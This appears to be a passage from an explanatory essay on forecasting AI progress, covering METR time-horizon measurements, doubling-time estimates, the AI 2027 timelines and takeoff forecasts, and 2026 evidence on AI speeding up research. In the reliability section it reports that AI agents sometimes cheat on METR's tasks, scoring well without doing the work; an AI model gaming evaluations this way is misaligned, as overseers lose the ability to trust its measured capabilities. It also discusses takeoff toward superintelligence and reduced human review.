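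Comparing percentages is supposed to avoid this problem, since planners in different fields may be unrealistic to a similar degree. There seems to be no large set of estimated and actual durations for machine-learning research with which to test that assumption. The objection is a good reason to distrust a precise figure borrowed from another field, but some uplift is still justified, because the unknown number of experiments adds to the ordinary causes of delay. A team with no better data could treat the IT figures as a minimum for the spread and add its own estimate of the chance of failure.

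A laboratory's own record is a better source. When a project starts, someone can write down the milestone, the estimate and the date, then add the outcome later, even if the project is abandoned. Ten projects are enough for a rough median ratio of actual to estimated time, but too few to show how often projects run extremely late. Laboratory leaders' public targets belong in a separate list from internal estimates, because they may also be meant to motivate staff or attract investors. A laboratory that starts using much better AI tools should give its recent projects more weight, since the old ratios come from a different way of working.

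## Using the length of human projects to date AI capabilities

Records of how long people take to do tasks can also be used to measure what AI systems can do. If the best system one year can do jobs that take a person an hour, and the best system the next year can do jobs that take a working day, a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when AI will manage a month-long project. Richard Ngo suggested rating AI this way in 2023. In his terms, a "1-month AGI" would outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month for the same task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) turned the idea into a measurement at METR, called the *time horizon*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled humans need.

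### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing stock trades run 30 times faster. Software scores every task.

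The researchers timed skilled professionals with an average of about five years of experience on more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. They estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the task's length t:

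chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t = h. The number β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 has a 77% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task. Its chance is 80% on a task of about 24 minutes, so its 80% horizon is about five times shorter than its 50% horizon. This is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

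A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's odds of success also vary between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

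### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons and found that the horizons had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, mainly because they give more weight to recent models. In January, METR (2026) published results from a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the same release, gives about 3.5 months for recent models. A dashboard by Poleg shows that METR's figures change with the period measured. After weighing this evidence in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo chose 4 months as the current doubling time and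 Lifland chose 4.5 months.

| Source | Models or method | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Released 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Poleg, from METR's data | All years, to April 2026 | 188 days | 3.8 times |
| Poleg, from METR's data | Since 2023 | 129 days | 7 times |
| Kokotajlo | Judgment, April 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

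The 89-day figure has the weakest support. It is based on models released over about two years, and METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting about five weeks after publishing the figure.

METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, and on the same day added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours". The increase from o3's 110 minutes to 16 hours is 3.1 doublings in about a year, or one every 3.8 months. This fits the estimates of about 4 months, although METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

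METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

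### From 16 hours to a month and a year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Going from 16 hours to a month takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 hours to a year takes log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7.0. The table counts from mid-April 2026, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Date | Time to a one-year horizon | Date |
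|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 301 days | February 2027 | 620 days | December 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | End of May 2027 | 28 months | August 2028 |
| 207 days | 700 days | March 2028 | 1,442 days | March 2030 |

Since 16 hours is a lower limit, the true dates on each trend could be earlier. If the horizon was really 32 hours, every date would be one doubling time earlier.

Kwa and colleagues made the same kind of calculation in 2025, and their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They added that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would put the date around 2027. Even the slowest row in the table now gives a date before their interval, because horizons have since grown faster than the 207-day trend.

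All these dates are for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, reaching the same task length at 80% success takes another log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at 4 months each. A system that finishes month-long tasks 80% of the time would then arrive in March 2028, compared with May 2027 for one that finishes them 50% of the time.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast based on time horizons was published with the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*, which they defined as an AI system that can do any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

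Jurkovic and Lifland's simpler method started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then chose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs, which Jurkovic set at 1.5 months and Lifland at 10 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if METR's tasks were like real work and had been timed on the best people, but he chose a much longer horizon because those conditions weren't met.

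The forecasters also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. We can calculate what each assumption implies for the two requirements, counting from March 2025. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

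| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each 10% shorter | Constant | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10.0 | August 2027 | December 2028 | February 2031 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | April 2028 | April 2031 | March 2039 |

Assuming that the doublings get shorter settles most of the forecast, whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. However large n is, the total never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon would become infinite by December 2028.

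Lifland and Jurkovic argue, by comparison with people, that each doubling of project length gets easier. Someone who can do a one-month project can probably do a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two seems harder. They admit that this may not apply to AI systems, which have so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. The data gave the idea little support at the time. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which also reaches infinity at a finite date.

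The full model adds time for making the system cheap and fast, and subtracts time because AI would speed up the research. Both forecasters' medians were 2027, with 80% intervals running to 2039 for Lifland and 2033 for Jurkovic. Lifland changed the model in May 2025 after feedback, and his median moved to 2029. His estimate from a separate method, which listed the abilities still missing after AI systems mastered a set of research tasks, moved from 2028 to 2030 in the same revision. Three professional forecasters they consulted gave a median of 2033 overall.

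### How the dates moved in 2026

Since *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues have changed their milestone to the *automated coder*, an AI so valuable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They report that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

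Kokotajlo had cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he had cut the 80% time horizon that an automated coder needs from 3 years to 1, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. We can calculate how much each change matters by assuming that doubling times are constant and that the 80% horizon is now 3.2 hours, a fifth of 16 hours.

- With the old inputs, it takes log₂(6,000/3.2) ≈ 10.9 doublings of 5.5 months, or 60 months.
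- With only the doubling time changed, it takes 43 months.
- With the requirement also cut to 2,000 hours, it takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months.

The faster doubling time accounts for about 16 of the 23 months saved, and the lower requirement for about six. Kokotajlo's dates are earlier than these because his model also includes AI speeding up research and doubling times getting shorter.

The threshold horizon is still a weak point, because nobody has measured what horizon an automated coder needs. Lifland's original 80% interval for the horizon a superhuman coder needs ran from one month to 1,200 years. That is almost 14 doublings, or more than five years at 4.5 months each. By August the group wrote of "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They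 now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, a change that moved their dates only slightly earlier.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean a system that a company would fire all its human researchers to keep. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecast mainly because of a METR estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. They also admit that their model was wrong, since it had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Others who read the same estimate changed their forecasts less. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of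 such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### How reliable the measurements are

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. A model with a horizon of 16 hours completes most of the shorter tasks, so its measured horizon depends mainly on these 31 tasks.

Even the timed lengths leave out failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. In the original tests, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about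 five months at a 4-month doubling time.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This makes sense because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

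Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard for AI systems either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. While the best models' horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range, they would have grown quickly even if the models had improved at a steady pace. A doubling time estimated from those years would be too short for longer tasks.

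Cheating now causes the largest uncertainty. Agents sometimes get a good score without doing the task, and METR's reviewers have to find these runs and decide how to count them. In June 2026 METR reported a time horizon of 11, 71 or over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. The highest figure is at least 25 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at 4 months per doubling. GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed the one-month horizon by the highest figure but was behind Mythos Preview by the lowest.

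### Is a long project many short tasks?

METR counts a month of work as a long task only if each step depends on what the worker learned before, not if it consists of 167 separate one-hour jobs. By its definition, 1,000 one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or many copies of a system could share them out. A forecaster who adds up the hours of such a project and assumes AI needs a time horizon that long to complete it will predict too late a date.

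When the steps of a task depend on one another, small failure rates add up. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, that chance is 1 − 0.5^(1/16) ≈ 4.2% per hour. A horizon of 167 hours requires a chance of 0.4%. In this model the 80% horizon would be ln 2 / ln 1.25 ≈ 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six. Success therefore falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks suggest. Agents may also notice and repair some of their mistakes.

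Accumulated context is a more serious problem for the extrapolation. The people METR times are new to the task. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors new to the code with the regular maintainers of METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did.

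So a month of work for somebody who knows the project may correspond to 5 to 18 months on METR's scale, which adds between 2.3 and 4.2 doublings. If we also require 80% reliability, the total starting from 16 hours is 8 to 10 doublings. At 4 months per doubling, that gives a date between December 2028 and July 2029, compared with May 2027 from the simplest calculation with the same doubling time. The correction could be too large, because a system that can work for a month might learn a project as a new employee does. This is partly why Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their target.

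### Results from real work

The test tasks are also tidier than real work, which often has no automatic score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as changing conditions or limited resources. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on the messier and the tidier ones. If the same is true of real work, the forecast dates should be later by a fixed amount, and the doubling time can stay the same.

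Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than METR's chart, and that the gap is widening. He finds that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted.

We can test this roughly with the success rates for unaided work from OpenAI, which rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones. Putting each group at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fitting METR's curve through the two points gives these horizons:

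| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About a year and a half |

The 50% horizon is far below 16 hours but has grown nearly as fast as METR's trend. The 80% horizon has hardly moved, which supports Naam, but it is less reliable because it extrapolates to 15-minute tasks from data on tasks of at least two hours. Both rows would be misleading if researchers had started delegating harder work as the agents improved. Taken at face value, the 50% row puts a one-month horizon on OpenAI's real tasks 6.2 doublings away, in May 2029, and a one-year horizon in late 2030.

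Some research work can't yet be given a time horizon, because fitting the curve requires some successes. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. For abilities where models have had no successes, a forecaster still has to start from the methods for forecasting things that have never happened.

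## Allowing for changing effort and for AI that speeds up research

IBM's engineers took 7.5 years to build Deep Blue, without any AI system that could write their code. A forecaster who uses that figure to estimate how long a new research programme will take has to correct for today's AI, larger staffs and greater computing power. The correction for AI can change a forecast more than any other, and the evidence on its size is recent and mixed.

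### More people and more computing power

Suppose a past programme took 6 years with 20 researchers, and a similar new one has 80. If progress sped up in proportion to the number of researchers, the new programme would take a year and a half. It will probably take longer, because people duplicate each other's work, have to coordinate, and wait for the same chips.

Economists often treat the pace of research as proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and a λ below 1 means diminishing returns. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess that 30 times as many researchers would make an AI laboratory with the same chips 3 times as fast, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. That implies λ = ln 3 / ln 30 ≈ 0.32. Four times the staff would then work 4^0.32 ≈ 1.6 times as fast, and the six-year programme would take 3.8 years, or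 between 2.9 and 5.1 years using the ends of the interval. But the guess is for a laboratory whose researchers are AI systems already working at 30 times human speed, so chips are unusually scarce. An ordinary laboratory would probably gain more from extra people.

Returns also diminish over time, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that steady progress has required more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

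More chips help too, because AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Even so, the median answer in an informal Twitter poll was that ten times the computing power would speed up research by between 1.2 and 2 times.

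A forecaster who extends a trend, such as the doubling of time horizons, needs a smaller correction. The trend already reflects the growth in staff, chips and AI assistance during the years it covers, so the forecast should change only if that growth speeds up or slows down. Applying the full speed-up from AI to such a trend would count part of the speed-up twice.

### Converting human-only time to calendar time

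*Human-only time*, W, is how long a piece of research would take if AI systems did not speed it up. The *speed-up*, m(t), is the factor by which AI assistance shortens research at time t, compared with the same staff and computing power without it. At a speed-up of 3, a laboratory does three months' worth of human-only work in one month. It reaches the milestone at the time T when the accumulated work equals W:

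∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt = W

If W is 4 years and the speed-up rises linearly from 1 today to 4 in three years, then m(t) = 1 + t. The work done by time T is T + T²/2, which reaches 4 when T = 2 years.

| Year | Speed-up during the year | Human-only years of work done | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 2 to 3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The project finishes after two years, before the speed-up reaches 4. Dividing the 4 years by the final speed-up of 4 would have given one year, half the right answer. If the speed-up instead stayed at 1 for two years and then jumped to 4, the project would take 2 + 2/4 = 2.5 years.

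Better tools come from research, so it can make more sense for the speed-up to rise with the work done than with the calendar. If it rises from a to b by the same percentage for each equal portion of the work, the time needed is

T = W × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

If W is 4 years and the speed-up rises from 1 to 4, this gives 4 × 0.75 / 1.386 ≈ 2.2 years. Most of that time goes to early work, because the laboratory does it with the weakest tools.

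### Why research speeds up less than coding

AI doesn't speed up every part of research equally. If it makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 80% of the work goes 10 times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster. Making that 80% go 100 times faster raises the overall speedup only to 4.8, and no speedup of that 80% alone can raise it above 5. Extending the tenfold speedup to 90% of the work raises it more, to 5.3.

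Three parts of AI research are hard to speed up. Experiments need chips, and a faster programmer doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Choosing which experiments to run takes judgment, which is hard to train into a model. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its researchers' coding agents produced between January and August 2026. People also have to review the results, which takes longer when AI systems produce more of them.

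The formula assumes that a laboratory keeps working in the same way. With almost free coding, it would plan different experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to allow for this when they estimated the effect of a superhuman coder, which they think would make coding about 100 times faster. They guessed at the separate gains from it:

- 1.5 to 3 times from giving all the chips to the most important project for a while, since its team no longer stops to write code
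- 1.2 to 2 times from redesigning research to use smaller experiments
- 1.2 to 2 times from wasting less computing power, for example by catching bugs before an experiment starts
- 1.1 to 1.5 times from testing more things in each experiment
- 0.8 to 1 times, a possible loss, because copies of one system share the same blind spots

Multiplying the geometric midpoints gives 2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8, which matches their result before they rounded it down to 5. The bottleneck formula would also give 5 if coding were 81% of the work.

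They made a similar list for an AI system that could also choose experiments, but rejected the resulting speed-up of 417 as too high. This is a reason to be wary of the figure of 5 as well, since multiplying several slightly optimistic guesses gives a very optimistic result.

### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

*Takeoff* is the period between AI that can automate much of AI research and AI far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training stops growing from then on. They divide the remaining progress into three gaps.

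The first ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which does the whole job of the best human researcher, 30 times faster and in many copies. The second ends with a *superintelligent AI researcher*, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher. The third ends with *artificial superintelligence*, which has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

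For each gap, they estimated the human-only time and the speed-up at its start and end, then simulated the calendar time. The fourth column gives our formula's result for the median inputs.

| Gap, by the milestone that ends it | Human-only time (median and 80% interval) | Speed-up | Calculated time | Their median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | July 2027 |
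| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | April 2028 |

The last two calculated times match the forecast's simulation. The simulation's median for the first gap is shorter than the calculated time, at 0.3 years (3.6 months), because it includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The simulation's three medians add up to about nine months, which would put superintelligence in December 2027, the date in the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecast's own median is four months later, because the steps have skewed distributions and the median of their total differs from the sum of their medians. The forecast's 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

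The 4-year estimate for the first gap combines several possibilities. They expect people to take about 2 years if a coder only needs new training exercises to become a researcher, and about 5 if those exercises also need much more computing power or if the problem requires a new scientific idea. They doubt it would take decades, because researchers overcame many similar obstacles in the decade after AlphaGo.

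The 19-year estimate assumes that each equal gain in ability requires total research to grow by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes 10 years of research to automate the company's median researcher and 5 more to match the best one, so total research grows by a factor of 15/10 = 1.5. The second gap is twice as wide, so the total has to grow by that factor twice more, which takes 15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years. If the 5 years were 10, the second gap would take 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years, about three times as long.

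For the speed-up of 25, they began with human researchers who work 30 times faster. Each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work, which they thought would cut efficiency to 22%, so research would go about 7 times faster. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best. After deducting for a lack of diversity, they got 26. The figures for computing power and talent relied partly on polls of six and eight people. A separate survey of five current or former employees of AI companies gave 24 after similar adjustments.

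The three gaps add up to 118 years of human-only work, but with the forecast's speed-ups they take about a year. If every speed-up were half as large, they would take about two years. But if the speed-up stayed at 5, they would take 118 / 5 ≈ 24 years. The forecast therefore depends much more on the speed-up continuing to grow than on its exact size at any milestone.

Three forecasters from the firm FutureSearch disagreed about this. They thought the second gap needed less human-only work, 11.5 years instead of 19, but expected it to take a year instead of 0.3 years. Those figures imply an average speed-up of only about 12 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

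### Why the next model gave later dates

In December 2025 the same group published a new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). With Lifland's median inputs, the old model had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder if time-horizon doublings get shorter, and September 2028 if they don't. The new one gave December 2031, between three and five years later. The group divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

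| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| New inputs, mostly about the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

The first row corrects two mistakes. The old model ignored that ideas get harder to find, so in it a constant speed-up of 2 permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. Suppose instead that efficiency doubles each time total research doubles, and that a laboratory has done 10 years of research so far. The next doubling takes 10 more years of human-only work, or 5 years at a speed-up of 2. The one after that takes 20 years of human-only work, or 10 years at the same speed-up.

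The old model also overestimated the speed-up from systems between those of 2025 and the superhuman coder. A bug caused about half of the error, and an optimistic choice of method caused the rest.

The new model also has a slower takeoff. In the old model, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if AI improved only at choosing and interpreting experiments. Still, the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Lifland then moved his own median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

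METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic showed that the model's speed-ups for present-day systems were too low, which made its dates too late. The correction for ideas getting harder to find would still apply with larger speed-ups.

### Speed-ups measured in 2026

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 hours of agent work for every hour of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000.

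These figures measure how much researchers use AI, so it is hard to infer a speed-up from them. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI's workforce would effectively be 4.1 times as large and, with a λ of 0.32, its research would go about 1.6 times as fast. An agent's day could be worth much more or less than that, since agents work quickly but often fail or need help. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had many more chips than in 2025. OpenAI doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these measures have risen.

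Better evidence comes from ordinary software companies, where researchers can compare people before and after they start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured in merged *pull requests*. A pull request is a change to the code that a programmer submits for others to check. The company put no limit on the use of AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most firms could expect.

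Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their preferred estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew over the following months. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the simplest calculation, adopting AI raised output by 42% on average, but two stricter methods gave only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

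Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, so a forecaster should be careful about applying a speed-up measured on a new project to an old one.

Review became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, though that measure misses many kinds of defect. A laboratory could speed up its research in the same way, but the risk of missing a mistake would be greater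 if the code trains or monitors a powerful model.

More code also doesn't mean proportionally more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They counted *commits*, the changes that programmers save. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the same developers worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became somewhat more common, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use.

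| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 (cited by Cunningham and colleagues) | About 8 times |
| Commits on GitHub (Demirer and colleagues) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests per developer at one company (He and colleagues) | 2.1 times, of which AI explains about 1.5 |
| Pace of model improvement at Anthropic (METR) | 1.9 times |
| Software projects on GitHub (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.5 times |
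| Software releases on GitHub (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.3 times |

If code is written 2.8 times as fast and releases come out 1.3 times as fast, as these figures suggest, the bottleneck formula gives an f of about 0.36. With that f, even infinitely fast coding would make releases come out only 1.6 times as fast. *AI 2027*'s speed-up of 5 corresponds to an f of 0.81. AI may be able to do a larger share of the work in AI research than in publishing software, but the gap between 0.36 and 0.81 is wide enough that 5 looks optimistic for a system that only codes.

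Demirer and colleagues' own estimate suggests an even tighter limit. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, of 0.25. At zero, they can't replace each other at all. In economists' standard formula, an elasticity of 0.5 gives exactly the bottleneck formula above. With 0.25, making 80% of the work infinitely fast speeds up the whole by 0.2^(−1/3) ≈ 1.7 times instead of 5.

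METR's speed-up of 1.9 is the most relevant figure in the table because it concerns AI research itself, though its interval extends well past 2. It compares the company's pace with that of an earlier period, so it may differ from m, which holds staff and computing power constant. A project that would take 4 years with human work alone would take 2.1 years at a steady speed-up of 1.9, and 3.1 years at 1.3. Using both is a reasonable way to show the uncertainty until someone measures the speed-up at several laboratories.

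### Whether the speed-up will keep growing

AI that speeds up research helps to produce better AI, which can speed up research further. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress keep accelerating even if staff and computing power stopped growing. They multiply the strengths of three links, and the product has to exceed 1:

1. *From research effort to better algorithms.* Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled. The ratio of the growth rates is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
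2. *From better algorithms to more capable models.* When efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, models gain roughly 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
3. *From more capable models to research effort.* This link is the hardest to measure. The loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%.

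To estimate the third link, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, but by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16). Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain over those 16 points, and they think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

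On their figures, AI can make research faster without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. But they also cite a newer estimate, by Anson Ho, that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which could reverse this result. If research effort still only triples, the first link rises to ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. However, research effort has probably grown faster than that too, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, and only the laboratories have the data to settle the question.

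The loop may pass the threshold and later fall back below it. AI could quickly improve the parts of training it is best at and then run out of improvements to make there. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. In the formula for calendar time, m would rise for a while and then level off, which would make *AI 2027*'s later gaps much longer. The loop could also get stronger, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips.

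AI researchers are divided on this as well. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first gets good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They agreed much less about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The agreement on the path is weak evidence, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues found many of them through contacts or the researchers' own papers on the subject.

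In the interviews, one professor predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would then try to remove people from the process by any means. That would raise f, as happened when the software company let AI tools take over much of its code review. Half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. Outsiders would then have to estimate the speed-up from whatever the companies chose to publish.

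## How past timing forecasts compare with what happened

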